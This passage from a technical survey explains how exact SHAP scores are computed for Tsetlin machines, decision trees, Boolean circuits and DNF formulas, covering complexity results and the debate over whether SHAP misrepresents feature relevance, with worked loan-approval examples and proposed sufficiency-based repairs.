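For Applicant 2's vote sum and a reference of all zeros, income and the guarantor have an interaction value of 1, as do income and collateral. Each feature in these pairs is worth more when the applicant also has the other. The guarantor and collateral have an interaction value of −1, because either one alone makes the negative clause ¬b∧¬c false. Ordinary SHAP scores give the guarantor and collateral equal credit, but don't show that one can replace the other.

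### Deeper trees and other summaries

For each test on a path, a conjunction can contain the feature, contain its negation or omit it. WOODELF therefore has to consider 3ᴰ conjunctions for a path with D tests, or 531,441 for twelve tests. *WOODELF-HD* (Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker, 2026) reduces this to 2ᴰ, or 4,096. A conjunction that omits a feature is the sum of two conjunctions, one with the feature and one with its negation, just as we split a into a∧b and a∧¬b. Its score therefore follows from theirs, and the program doesn't need to store it.

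On the IEEE-CIS data, with trees of depth 12, the new version took 104 seconds, 33 times faster than the original, which took 58 minutes. At depth 15, it took 285 seconds, 162 times faster than PLTreeShap's time as estimated from a single tree. At depth 21, it took three hours on a CPU and 12 minutes on a GPU, while both older methods ran out of memory. The new version gains little on shallow trees, and at depth 6 the original was slightly faster on a CPU. Running time still grows exponentially with depth, and it is an open question whether an algorithm can avoid this without comparing every pair of rows.

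*WOODELF++* (Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker, 2026) applies the same conjunctions to partial dependence plots, which show how a model's average output changes as one feature varies. In SHAP terms, each point on the plot is the value of a one-feature coalition. On the IEEE-CIS data, WOODELF++ computed five points for every feature in 14.5 seconds, compared with 99 seconds for FastPD, the fastest earlier program, and almost an hour for the widely used scikit-learn library.

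*WOODELF++* also computes interactions among any number of features. Its running time for this grows exponentially only with the length of a path, while FastPD's can grow exponentially with the number of features in a tree. On the same data, *WOODELF++* took 275 seconds, and FastPD is estimated to need more than a million years.

A Tsetlin machine doesn't need the conversion from paths to clauses. But its clauses can have far more literals than a tree path has tests, so a table of every pattern may be too large. We can instead apply the baseline formula directly, with one pass through the literals for each reference input. The bankruptcy machine with 379 literals would need about 38,000 literal checks to explain one company against 100 references. If all inputs are equally likely, we don't need reference inputs, because the scores depend only on how many literals of each clause are true and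 how many are false.

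## Which rule-based models allow exact SHAP scores

We can calculate exact SHAP scores for a Tsetlin machine's vote sum because it is a weighted sum of clauses. The label of a DNF generally isn't such a sum. For example, an applicant with verified income (a), a guarantor (b) and collateral (c) satisfies both clauses of (a∧b)∨(a∧c), so adding up the clauses gives 2, but the label is 1. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) notes that exact Shapley values are generally feasible only when an algorithm can exploit the model's structure. For labels, a certain kind of Boolean circuit has the right structure.

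### Circuits that count each applicant once

A Boolean circuit computes a formula step by step with AND, OR and NOT gates. We can write the loan policy as the circuit a∧(b∨(¬b∧c)), which has two useful properties:

- It is decomposable, which means that the inputs of each AND gate have no features in common. One AND gate joins a to a part with only b and c, and the other joins ¬b to c.
- It is deterministic, which means that two inputs of an OR gate are never true together. Here, b and ¬b∧c cannot both be true.

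If the features are independent, these properties let us calculate the average label by multiplying at AND gates and adding at OR gates, which gives 1/2·(1/2 + 1/2·1/2) = 3/8. The shorter formula a∧(b∨c) is decomposable but not deterministic. The same arithmetic would double-count applicants with both a guarantor and collateral, giving 1/2·(1/2 + 1/2) = 1/2, which is too high.

Arenas and colleagues extend this calculation to SHAP scores. The Shapley formula gives equal weight to all feature sets of the same size, so we need only one total for each size. For every gate g, the algorithm stores a table with the entries

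$$\alpha_g(\ell)=\sum_{|S|=\ell}\mathbb E\big[g\mid z_i=x_i\text{ for all }i\in S\big],$$

where S runs over the sets of ℓ features that occur below the gate. The algorithm fills in the tables from the bottom of the circuit to the top:

- For a feature that is 1 with probability p and has the value x in the input, the table is (p, x).
- For a NOT gate with m features below it, the entry is $\binom{m}{\ell}$ minus the entry of its input.
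- For an OR gate, the tables of the two inputs are added.
- For an AND gate, the tables are convolved: $\alpha_g(\ell)=\sum_{i+j=\ell}\alpha_{g_1}(i)\,\alpha_{g_2}(j)$.

The OR rule requires both inputs to have the same features. If one input lacks m of them, the algorithm first convolves that input's table with the binomial coefficients $\binom{m}{0},\dots,\binom{m}{m}$. This has the same effect as adding an always-true condition like c∨¬c.

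To score feature i, we fill in the tables twice, once with the feature set to 1 and once with it set to 0. If γ and δ are the two tables at the output gate, the score is

$$\phi_i=(x_i-p_i)\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\frac{k!\,(n-k-1)!}{n!}\,(\gamma_k-\delta_k).$$

Here are the tables for the guarantor's score when all inputs are equally likely and we explain the decision on Applicant 1, who has income and a guarantor but no collateral:

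| Part of the circuit | Guarantor set to 1 | Guarantor set to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1/2, 1 | 1/2, 1 |
| c | 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 0 |
| ¬b∧c | 0, 0 | 1/2, 0 |
| b∨(¬b∧c) | 1, 1 | 1/2, 0 |
| a∧(b∨(¬b∧c)) | 1/2, 3/2, 1 | 1/4, 1/2, 0 |

The differences in the last row are 1/4, 1 and 1, and their weights are 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3. The score is therefore 1/2·(1/12 + 1/6 + 1/3) = 7/24, as before.

*The Tractability of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations over Deterministic and Decomposable Boolean Circuits* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2020) gives a version for uniform inputs that needs only whole numbers. For each k, it counts the accepted inputs that agree with x on exactly k features. With the guarantor set to 1, the lender accepts when the other two features are (1,0) or (1,1). The first pair agrees with Applicant 1 on both features and the second on one, and these two counts are enough to recover the table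 (1/2, 3/2, 1).

The time to compute one score grows in proportion to the size of the circuit times the square of the number of features, if we ignore the extra time needed for arithmetic on long fractions. The algorithm also works for features with more than two values, using gates such as "income = part-time".

Decision trees are covered because we can easily turn them into such circuits. A test of x with branches A and B becomes (x∧A)∨(¬x∧B). The two sides of the OR can't both be true, and the AND gates are decomposable as long as no path tests a feature twice. The loan tree becomes a∧(b∨(¬b∧c)) once we remove the branches that end in refusal. The literal ¬b, which distorted the literal counts, makes this circuit deterministic. For the 40-test tree with 20 documents and 20 substitutes, going through every feature set would mean evaluating more than a trillion sets, while the circuit has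 only a few hundred connections.

Some circuits of this kind are exponentially smaller than any equivalent tree. Researchers have also compiled Bayesian classifiers, binary neural networks and random forests into them, although this can take a lot of computation.

### Average labels are enough

Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) prove more generally, in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, that for independent features, computing a model's SHAP scores is as hard as computing its expected output, up to a polynomial factor. One direction follows from efficiency, the property that the scores add up to f(x) minus the expected output. Subtracting their sum from f(x) therefore gives the expected output.

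For the other direction, choose a number z > 0 and imagine that we fix each feature to its value in x with probability z/(1+z), and otherwise draw it from its usual distribution. The features are still independent, and feature j is now 1 with probability $(p_j+z\,x_j)/(1+z)$. With n features, the chance of fixing exactly the set S is $z^{|S|}/(1+z)^n$. If $v_k$ is the sum of the expected outputs over all sets of k features, then

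$$(1+z)^n\,\mathbb E_z[f]=\sum_{k=0}^{n}z^k v_k .$$

Computing the left side for n + 1 different values of z gives n + 1 linear equations, which determine all the $v_k$. We do this once with feature i set to 1 and once with it set to 0. The results replace γ and δ in the formula above, so we don't need gate tables.

This result implies that SHAP scores take polynomial time for linear regression, decision trees and sums of trees, because their expected outputs do. More surprisingly, it also implies that SHAP scores are #P-hard for the probabilities of a logistic regression, even with uniform inputs. Logistic regression applies the logistic function to a weighted sum, and the weighted sum alone is easy to explain. Similarly, a sum of rule votes is easier to explain than the label computed from it.

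### DNF formulas

With uniform inputs, SHAP scores also reveal how many inputs a classifier accepts. Arenas and colleagues write this as

$$\#\{z:f(z)=1\}=2^n\Big(f(x)-\sum_i\phi_i\Big).$$

For Applicant 1, the scores add up to 5/8, so the lender accepts 8·(1 − 5/8) = 3 of the eight kinds of applicant. In the same way, we can use exact SHAP scores to count the inputs that satisfy any DNF. That counting problem is #P-hard, so computing exact SHAP scores for a DNF is too. The same is true of decision lists, because we can turn any DNF into one.

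The formula also shows that a circuit needs both properties. Using the rule that a∧b equals ¬(¬a∨¬b), we can rewrite any circuit without AND gates, which makes it trivially decomposable, or without OR gates, which makes it trivially deterministic. If either property alone were enough, we could count the satisfying inputs of every circuit in polynomial time.

A known randomized algorithm estimates the number of satisfying inputs of a DNF to within any chosen percentage, in polynomial time. But Arenas and colleagues prove that no such algorithm exists for approximating SHAP scores unless NP = RP. RP is the class of problems that randomized algorithms can solve in polynomial time with errors in only one direction, and most researchers believe it is smaller than NP.

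Suppose a lender has an approval policy in DNF and adds the rule "if the manager agrees (m), approve". For an applicant whose manager agrees, m has a score of zero exactly when the original policy already approves everyone. An estimate with a small percentage error must be zero when the true score is zero and nonzero otherwise. Computing such estimates would therefore be enough to decide whether a DNF is always true, which is a coNP-complete problem.

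This argument fails for formulas without negations, for which it is easy to check whether they are always true. A second proof covers them, even if no clause has more than two literals, as in (a∧b)∨(a∧c). It starts with a group of people, some of whom know each other. Each person becomes a feature, and each pair of strangers becomes a clause. The formula is false exactly when the selected people all know one another. If we add a rule m as before, its score for the input of all ones is a weighted count of such circles of acquaintances. Replacing each person with many copies who all know each other makes large circles dominate the count. Even a rough estimate could then distinguish a group that has a circle of m people from one whose largest circle has at most m/3, which is NP-hard. (Here m stands for a number of people rather than the manager.)

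Ranking features is also hard. Arenas and colleagues prove that, unless NP = RP, no randomized polynomial-time algorithm can reliably decide which of two features has the higher score, even for negation-free DNFs with at most three literals per clause. Their proof constructs formulas with known scores. An algorithm that could rank features could compare an unknown score with these known ones and locate it to within 90% of its value, which the earlier result rules out.

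Sampling can still estimate a score to within a fixed absolute error, because these results concern percentage errors and exact comparisons. We draw a random order of the features and a random reference input, and record how the label changes when the feature switches to its value in x. Each change is −1, 0 or 1, so by a standard bound, averaging about 74,000 draws gives an estimate within 0.01 of the true score with 95% confidence, however many features there are. Sampling can't distinguish a tiny score from zero, or reliably rank two features whose scores are almost equal.

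### The label of a Tsetlin machine

Computing exact SHAP scores is at least as hard for voting machines as for DNFs. The argument in this subsection is our own. It uses the earlier construction in which a voting machine imitates a DNF. The DNF's clauses are positive, and two negative clauses, x and ¬x, together contribute a constant −1. To keep equal numbers of positive and negative clauses, we can add clauses that never fire, such as x∧¬x.

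For the loan policy, the positive clauses are a∧b and a∧c, and the negative ones are a and ¬a. Applicant 1 gets a vote sum of 0, Applicant 2 gets 1, and anyone who satisfies neither positive clause gets −1. The labels match those of the original loan machine.

Because this conversion works for every DNF and barely changes its size, all the negative results for DNFs also apply to Tsetlin machines. Computing exact SHAP scores for a Tsetlin machine's label is #P-hard. Unless NP = RP, no efficient algorithm can approximate the scores to within a fixed percentage or reliably compare two of them.

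Exact SHAP scores for the same machine's vote sum are still easy to compute. The constant −1 contributes nothing to any score, and the clause formulas give (12/24, 9/24, −9/24) for Applicant 1. But these scores can't replace the label scores, which are (10/24, 7/24, −2/24). For the vote sum, the scores of collateral and the guarantor are equal in size and opposite in sign, but for the label, collateral is much less important than the guarantor.

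These are worst-case results, and a particular trained machine may be easier. With 20 features, a computer can evaluate all the roughly one million inputs. A machine with many features might also compile into a small circuit, but nothing guarantees this.

### When features depend on one another

The results so far assume independent features. Marzouk and colleagues drop this assumption and study empirical distributions, in which every row of a dataset is equally likely, and hidden Markov models. In a hidden Markov model, an unobserved state changes from one feature to the next and determines the probabilities of each feature's values. Hidden Markov models include independent features and empirical distributions as special cases.

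In the table, "easy" means polynomial time and "hard" means at least NP-hard:

| Output to explain | Value function | Independent | Empirical | Hidden Markov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree or sum of trees | Interventional | Easy | Easy | Easy |
| Decision tree or sum of trees | Conditional | Easy | Hard | Hard |
| Label from a vote of trees | Interventional | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| Label from a vote of trees | Conditional | Hard | Hard | Hard |

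Each clause of a Tsetlin machine can be written as a small tree, so the machine's vote sum can be treated as a sum of trees. Its exact SHAP scores are therefore easy to compute only for some choices of value function and distribution.

Conditional scores can be hard to compute even for a trivial model, such as that of the lender who looks only at income. The interventional version gives income all the credit. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that the conditional scores are #P-hard to compute under an empirical distribution. Finding the expected label for one set of known features takes a single pass through the data, but different sets select different rows, and the number of sets is exponential in the number of features. The scores are also NP-hard to compute under a naive Bayes distribution, in which all other features are independent given one particular feature.

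Path-dependent SHAP, which uses row counts from when a tree was trained, is fast but doesn't solve this problem. It takes time proportional to TLD² for T trees with L leaves and depth D, according to Sarpong and Commey. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) describes it as the most widely used variant for tree ensembles because of its speed. But Van den Broeck and colleagues give an example where the original algorithm does not return the exact conditional scores. Their hardness result implies that, under standard assumptions, no corrected version could be exact and still run in polynomial time.

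Distributions without hidden states offer a useful exception. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations under Markovian Distributions* (2024) proves that if each feature depends only on the one before it, conditional scores take polynomial time for decision trees and for DNFs in which no two clauses are ever true together. The bits of a thermometer-encoded number have this structure. If "at least 3" is false, "at least 4" must be false too, and if "at least 3" is true, the earlier bits add no information about "at least 4". Conditional scores could therefore avoid averaging over impossible codes. The paper leaves open whether the result extends to all deterministic and decomposable circuits.

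Baseline scores are easy to compute for decision trees and sums of trees, but not for majority votes of trees. Marzouk and colleagues show this with a CNF formula that has m groups of literals. They build one tree per group, which votes 1 if the group is true and an extra feature x is 1. Another m − 1 trees always vote 0, so the majority is 1 only if x is 1 and every group is true. The input is all ones and the reference is all zeros, so mixtures of the two include every possible input. The score of x is positive exactly when some input satisfies the formula, and deciding whether one exists is NP-complete.

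The same idea works for a Tsetlin machine, again by our own derivation. We give the machine one negative clause per group, which fires when all the group's literals are false. We also add the negative clause ¬x. No positive clause ever fires. The label is then 1 only if x is 1 and every group is true, so baseline scores for the label are NP-hard too.

### A few large trees or many small ones

Bassan and colleagues found that the difficulty of computing SHAP scores for a tree ensemble, like that of finding sufficient reasons, depends more on the number of trees than on their size. With independent features, computing the scores remains #P-hard for ensembles of many trees, even if each tree has a small constant size.

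Exact SHAP scores can be computed in polynomial time if the number of trees is fixed. An input reaches one leaf in each tree, so k trees with m leaves each have at most mᵏ combinations of leaves. Each combination that an input can reach is a conjunction with a known label, and no input belongs to two of them. We can therefore get the SHAP scores by adding up the Shapley values of the combinations that give label 1. Three trees with 64 leaves each have at most 262,144 combinations, but 100 such trees have up to about 10¹⁸⁰. Bassan and colleagues also show that, under standard assumptions, no algorithm can entirely remove the number of trees from the exponent of m.

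They conclude that a few deep trees are better than many shallow ones if exact explanations matter, which puts Tsetlin machines at a disadvantage.

Computing exact SHAP scores for the label of a single perceptron is #P-hard, but dynamic programming can do it in polynomial time if the weights are small integers. A Tsetlin machine whose clauses each have a single literal is a perceptron with small integer weights, so the scores for its label can be computed in polynomial time even though the general problem is hard.

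### SHAP scores compared with sufficient reasons

If we can compute exact SHAP scores for a label in polynomial time under every product distribution, we can also find a sufficient reason in polynomial time. To test whether a set of features guarantees an approval, we set the probability of each feature in the set to 0 or 1, to match the applicant, and the probability of every other feature to 1/2. We can then compute the average label from the SHAP scores, and it is 1 exactly when the set guarantees the approval. The deletion algorithm finds a sufficient reason with one such test per feature.

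Reasons can be easy to check even when SHAP scores are hard to compute. In a DNF without negations, changing a feature from 1 to 0 can never turn a rejection into an approval. We can therefore test whether a set of feature values guarantees an approval by setting all other features to 0 and evaluating the formula once. Computing SHAP scores for such formulas, however, is #P-hard.

The table gives the computational complexity of both explanations when features are independent. "Hard" in the last column means that no polynomial-time algorithm always finds a sufficient reason unless P = NP.

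| Model | Exact SHAP score | One sufficient reason |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Deterministic and decomposable circuit | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Fixed number of voting trees | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Perceptron | #P-hard, but polynomial for small integer weights | Polynomial |
| DNF without negations | #P-hard | Polynomial |
| DNF | #P-hard | Polynomial for refusals, hard for approvals |
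| Decision list | #P-hard | Hard |
| Any number of voting trees | #P-hard | Hard |
| Tsetlin machine, label | #P-hard | Hard |
| Tsetlin machine, vote sum | Polynomial | Hard, if the reason must guarantee a minimum vote sum |

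## Whether SHAP scores misrepresent which features matter

Applicant 1 has verified income and a guarantor, and these secure the loan with or without collateral. Collateral is therefore irrelevant to this approval, yet its SHAP score is −1/12. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, argue that scores like this make SHAP unsuitable for explaining decisions. Their argument has four steps:

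1. A feature's importance to a decision should reflect its relevance, meaning whether it occurs in at least one sufficient reason.
2. An irrelevant feature should therefore score zero, and a relevant feature should not.
3. Exact SHAP scores break both of these rules.
4. The scores can therefore mislead people who rely on them.

Marques-Silva supports the first step by arguing that a feature should get no importance if no feature-selection method could pick it. Huang and Marques-Silva also appeal to Occam's razor. If a set of features guarantees a decision and contains an irrelevant feature, some smaller set without that feature also guarantees the decision, so there is no reason to mention the irrelevant feature.

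Anyone can check the third step by calculation. Huang and Marques-Silva illustrate a nonzero score for an irrelevant feature with the formula (x₁∧x₂∧¬x₃)∨(x₁∧x₃), which is the loan policy a∧(b∨c) in another form. They explain the refusal of the applicant (0,0,1), who has only collateral. The lack of income guarantees this refusal, so the guarantor and collateral are irrelevant, but their SHAP scores are −1/24 and 2/24.

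Across the eight kinds of applicant, there are nine cases where a feature is irrelevant to the loan policy's decision, and the feature's SHAP score is nonzero in all nine. The largest is 5/24, for the income of the refused applicant (1,0,0). But ranking features by the size of their scores still puts the relevant ones first in every decision. SHAP scores have more serious faults for some other classifiers.

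### A relevant feature with no score, and an irrelevant one with the highest

Consider the lender who asks people with verified income for a guarantor and people without it for collateral, which gives (a∧b)∨(¬a∧c). Someone with all three features has the sufficient reasons {a,b} and {b,c}, so income is relevant. Huang and Marques-Silva use the same function and input, with numbered features, and find that income's SHAP score is exactly zero. The table shows why:

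| What we already know | Expected label | After learning a = 1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Guarantor | 3/4 | 1 | 1/4 |
| Collateral | 3/4 | 1/2 | −1/4 |
| Guarantor and collateral | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Income determines which document the lender checks. In this case, it makes the guarantor count and the collateral irrelevant. These two effects have equal weight in the Shapley formula and cancel, so income scores 0. The guarantor scores 3/8 and the collateral 1/8, so a bar chart of the scores would show no bar for income.

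Huang and Marques-Silva also give a function in which an irrelevant feature has the highest score. In loan terms, a lender makes a special offer to people who live in a certain region and have exactly two of income, guarantor and collateral. Someone in the region who has all three gets no offer. Anyone with all three would get no offer wherever they lived, so region is irrelevant. Yet region scores 0.17, while the other three features score −0.12 each.

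Region gets this score because learning that someone lives there doubles the chance of an offer, unless we already know that the person has all three of the other features. The score is positive although the decision is a refusal, so a reader who looks at the signs would sensibly conclude that region counted in the person's favour and that the other three features caused the refusal. But features are commonly ranked by absolute score, which would put region first.

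However, the sign of a score doesn't always separate relevant features from irrelevant ones. When applicant (0,0,1) is refused, the irrelevant guarantor has a negative score, and so does the missing income, which guarantees the refusal.

### How often the faults occur

To see how common such cases are, Huang and Marques-Silva went through all 65,536 Boolean functions of four features. Each function has 16 possible inputs, so there are 1,048,576 decisions in total.

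| Fault | Functions with at least one case | Share of functions | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a nonzero score | 65,320 | 99.67% | 781,696 |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 40,448 | 61.72% | 105,184 |
| A relevant feature scores zero | 7,800 | 11.90% | 43,008 |
| One decision has both a nonzero irrelevant feature and a relevant feature with zero | 2,592 | 3.96% | 5,728 |

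These percentages count a function as faulty if even one of its 16 decisions is faulty. The share of faulty decisions is much smaller. Irrelevant features outrank relevant ones in at most 10% of decisions, and relevant features score zero in at most 4.1%. In just over 1,500 decisions, every irrelevant feature outranks every relevant one.

Most of these functions are arbitrary tables of zeros and ones, unlike anything a lender would use. Huang and Marques-Silva therefore also trained decision trees on six benchmark datasets with six to ten Boolean features. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in 995 of the trees' 3,200 possible decisions, or 31%. By tree, the share was 3% for one and over 55% for three others. In one decision of a tree with nine features, two irrelevant features ranked second and third, ahead of six relevant ones. No relevant feature scored zero in any of the six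 trees.

Enumeration is impossible for larger functions, since there are already more than four billion functions of five features. Huang and Marques-Silva instead prove that functions with these faults exist for arbitrarily large numbers of features. The proofs give little indication of how common such functions are. For four features, the construction for the first fault guarantees only about 250 functions with that fault, while enumeration found 65,320.

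### Models with numerical outputs

The faults are not limited to classifiers. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, give an example with a regression tree, which predicts a number. We can rescale it into a lender's credit limits:

| | No guarantor | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|
| No verified income | 250 | 1,250 |
| Verified income | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Someone with both an income and a guarantor gets a limit of 1,000, and the income alone is enough to set that limit. But income's SHAP score is zero and the guarantor's is 125. Income scores zero because SHAP averages two changes that cancel out. If we know nothing about the person, learning that they have an income raises the expected limit from 875 to 1,000. If we already know they have a guarantor, learning about the income lowers the expected limit from 1,125 to 1,000.

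With numerical outputs, relevance also depends on which outputs we treat as the same. If we ignore differences of up to 300, having a guarantor is enough to ensure a limit close to 1,000, so this feature becomes relevant.

Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, describe a decision tree with four features in which the two relevant features both have SHAP scores of zero and the two irrelevant ones score −0.042 and −0.208. They chose the values of some leaves to produce this result. They could do this because SHAP averages over parts of the input space that don't affect whether the decision is guaranteed, so changing the outputs there changes the scores but not the sufficient reasons.

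*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that the faults also occur without sudden jumps in the output, in Lipschitz-continuous functions, whose output can change only at a limited rate, and in differentiable functions. SHAP scores depend only on the average output for each set of known features, and many functions share the same averages. One example in the paper is a function of two numbers between 0 and 2, designed to have the same averages, and therefore the same scores, as a simpler model whose scores are misleading.

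### What the scores measure instead

The examples show that SHAP scores don't track relevance. Whether this is a defect depends on the first step of the argument, that importance should track relevance.

Learning that Applicant 1 has no collateral lowers the expected label from 3/8 to 1/4. The lack of collateral is therefore evidence for someone predicting the lender's decision from partial information, and a score of zero would hide it. But an applicant would be wrong to take the negative score as a sign that collateral would have made a difference, because the loan was already assured without it.

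Huang and Marques-Silva cite Štrumbelj and Kononenko's early paper on Shapley-based explanations, which states that a feature with "no influence on the prediction" gets a contribution of zero. They take this to mean that irrelevant features should score zero. In SHAP's game, however, a feature has no influence if learning its value never changes the expected output. Learning the value of collateral does change the expected output, so its nonzero score is consistent with the axioms.

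Huang and Marques-Silva also observe that once the known features guarantee a decision, learning another feature adds nothing to that feature's SHAP score, so the score comes entirely from sets of features that leave the decision open. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) concludes that some of the sets in the Shapley formula should not count. Excluding them is reasonable if we want to know what guaranteed the decision, but we need them to predict the decision from partial information.

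Relevance also has a weakness as a standard, because a tiny change to the model can make an irrelevant feature relevant. Suppose the lender adds twenty warning flags and refuses anyone who has collateral and all twenty flags. Applicant 1 has no flags. Income and a guarantor no longer ensure approval by themselves, but they do when combined with having no collateral. Collateral is now relevant, although the new rule affects fewer than one in a million applicants if all inputs are equally likely. The SHAP score for collateral remains within a millionth of −1/12. By the second step of the argument, nearly the same score was a fault before the change and is acceptable afterwards.

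The argument is therefore convincing only against using SHAP to find the facts that guaranteed a decision. Even exact SHAP scores can point to the wrong features for that purpose. The argument doesn't show that the scores are wrong as measures of how information changes the expected output.

The fourth step, that the scores mislead people, is plausible when an irrelevant feature ranks highest. But the evidence consists only of functions and their scores. How often people draw the wrong conclusion would depend on what they think a SHAP score means, and measuring this would require experiments with users.

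### Whether uniform inputs cause the faults

Huang and Marques-Silva treat all inputs as equally likely. To see how much this matters, suppose that the features are still independent, but that verified income, a guarantor and collateral occur with probabilities $p_a$, $p_b$ and $p_c$. The definition of SHAP then gives collateral the following score for Applicant 1:

$$\phi_c=-\frac{p_c(1-p_b)(1+2p_a)}{6}.$$

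With all three probabilities at 1/2, the score is −1/12. If 95% of applicants have a guarantor, it shrinks to about −0.008. It is exactly zero only if nobody has collateral or everybody has a guarantor. So the uniform distribution affects the size of the score but isn't why it differs from zero.

The zero score for a relevant feature is more of a coincidence. For the lender with two routes to approval, the income of someone with all three features scores

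$$\phi_a=\frac{(1-p_a)(p_b-p_c)}{2}.$$

This score is zero only if guarantors and collateral are equally common, or in the trivial case where everyone has verified income. If 60% of people have a guarantor, 40% have collateral and half have verified income, the score is 0.05. A different distribution would remove this zero but could create one in another function.

In the special-offer example, suppose a share q of people live in the region and the other features remain evenly split. Region then scores 11(1−q)/32, and each of the other features scores −(11+q)/96. Region has the largest absolute score when q is below 11/17, or about 65%. If 95% of people live there, its score falls to about 0.02, and the others score about −0.12 each. The fault can therefore occur without uniform inputs, but only if living in the region is informative.

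Sufficient reasons are the same in all these cases, because they depend on which inputs are possible and not on how common they are.

### Other objections and replies

One could also object that relevance covers every minimal sufficient reason, including long ones, when only the shortest should count. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) replies that most of the published examples have only one sufficient reason, which is therefore the shortest. Applicant 1 and the special offer each have only one, while the lender with two routes has two that are equally short.

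The same paper reports that SHAP scores also fail to match the features that change in adversarial examples, which are inputs close to the original that get a different label. For the person who was refused the special offer, giving up any one of the three relevant features (income, guarantor or collateral) would lead to an offer, but changing region, the feature with the highest score, would not.

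The NeurIPS conference, which published the original SHAP paper, rejected the refutation paper in 2023. Huang and Marques-Silva disclose the rejection in the refutation paper and recommend reading the public reviews. *Communications of the ACM* published a version of the argument in 2024.

### Shapley values based on sufficiency

Létoffé and colleagues no longer blame Shapley values themselves. They attribute the faults to the value function, the expected output, and propose replacing it with

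$$v(S)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the features in } S \text{ guarantee the decision},\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In 1954, Shapley and Shubik used games of this kind to measure voting power, giving a coalition 1 if it can win a vote and 0 if it can't. When features are added one at a time, in any order, exactly one of them completes a set that guarantees the prediction. A feature's score is the share of orders in which it completes the set.

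For Applicant 1, whichever of income and guarantor comes second completes the guarantee, so the scores are (1/2, 1/2, 0). For Applicant 2, who has all three features, the guarantee requires income and at least one other feature. This is the three-person game that introduced the Shapley value, so the scores are (2/3, 1/6, 1/6).

Létoffé and colleagues prove that these scores are zero exactly for the irrelevant features. Adding an irrelevant feature to a set of fixed features never makes the set guarantee the decision if it didn't already. A relevant feature does this whenever the other features in one of its sufficient reasons come before it in the order and all remaining features come after it. No contribution is negative, so a relevant feature's contributions cannot cancel out. Létoffé and colleagues also prove that contrastive reasons lead to the same scores if v(S) is 1 when changing features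 in S can change the decision.

A simpler alternative is to count sufficient reasons. Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey call this formal feature attribution, and a feature's score is the share of a decision's sufficient reasons that contain it. The table compares the scores for income, guarantor and collateral:

| Applicant | Sufficient reasons | SHAP, label | Shapley, sufficiency | Share of reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
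| 1: (1,1,0) | {a,b} | 10/24, 7/24, −2/24 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 2: (1,1,1) | {a,b}, {a,c} | 11/24, 2/24, 2/24 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 1, 1/2, 1/2 |
| (1,0,0) | {b,c} | 5/24, −7/24, −7/24 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 1, 1 |
| (0,0,0) | {a}, {b,c} | −5/24, −2/24, −2/24 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 |

The last row shows a weakness of counting reasons. All three features get the same share, even though the lack of income is enough on its own to refuse this applicant and the lack of a guarantor matters only together with the lack of collateral. Huang and Marques-Silva had suggested a similar count that gives more weight to shorter reasons. It would rank income first, as the sufficiency-based Shapley value does.

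Both repairs also fix the published counterexamples. For the lender with two routes, someone with all three features gets sufficiency-based scores of 1/6 for income, 2/3 for the guarantor and 1/6 for collateral. For the special offer, region gets a score of 0 and each of the other features gets 1/3. When the lender adds the rule about twenty flags, collateral's score for Applicant 1 rises only from 0 to about 0.0002, so the repaired score is much less sensitive to rare exceptions than relevance is.

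The repairs also lose information. SHAP gives Applicant 1's income a higher score than the guarantor, because every successful applicant needs income, while collateral can replace a guarantor. The repaired scores for income and the guarantor are equal, because this applicant needed both. These scores also have no signs, so they don't show that the refused applicant (1,0,0) had income in their favour. The sufficiency-based Shapley values add up to 1 for every decision, whether the lender approves almost everyone or almost nobody.

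Other measures of voting power can use the same value function. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) builds scores from two of them. The Banzhaf index uses all sets of the other features instead of all orders. A feature's index is the share of those sets for which adding the feature completes the guarantee. For Applicant 2, the indices are (3/4, 1/4, 1/4), which rank the features in the same order as the Shapley values but don't add up to 1.

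### A milder repair

Létoffé and colleagues also propose a smaller change that works with existing software. It replaces the model's output with 1 if it equals the output for the original input, or is within a set tolerance of it, and with 0 otherwise. SHAP then explains this new function. For the credit limits, with a tolerance below 250, income scores 1/2 and the guarantor scores 0.

They tested the idea on six small decision trees from earlier counterexamples, each with 16 or 24 possible inputs. The ordinary SHAP tool ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one 4 to 15 times per tree, and the modified version never did. But the change helps only models with more than two outputs. For a Boolean classifier, the new function is either the original label or its opposite, so Applicant 1's scores stay the same, and a refused applicant's scores only change sign.

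### What the repairs cost

Létoffé and colleagues show that sufficiency-based scores are NP-hard to compute even for deterministic and decomposable circuits, although exact SHAP scores for these circuits take polynomial time when the features are independent. Any score that is zero exactly for the irrelevant features can be used to test relevance, and that test is NP-complete for these circuits. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) makes the same point about all such measures and calls the high complexity "inescapable". For decision trees, testing relevance takes polynomial time, so this obstacle doesn't arise.

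Another problem is that formal feature attribution requires a list of all the sufficient reasons, or at least a good sample of them. The tree with 20 documents and 20 substitutes has more than a million reasons for a single decision.

If having a feature never hurts an applicant, as in the lender's policy, we can test whether the known features guarantee an approval with one run of the model. We set all the other features to 0, which is the worst case. Baseline SHAP does the same with a reference input of all zeros, which is why that version also gave (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (2/3, 1/6, 1/6). For refusals, the worst case is a reference of all ones. This shortcut fails when a feature can help some applicants and hurt others, as income does for the lender with two routes.

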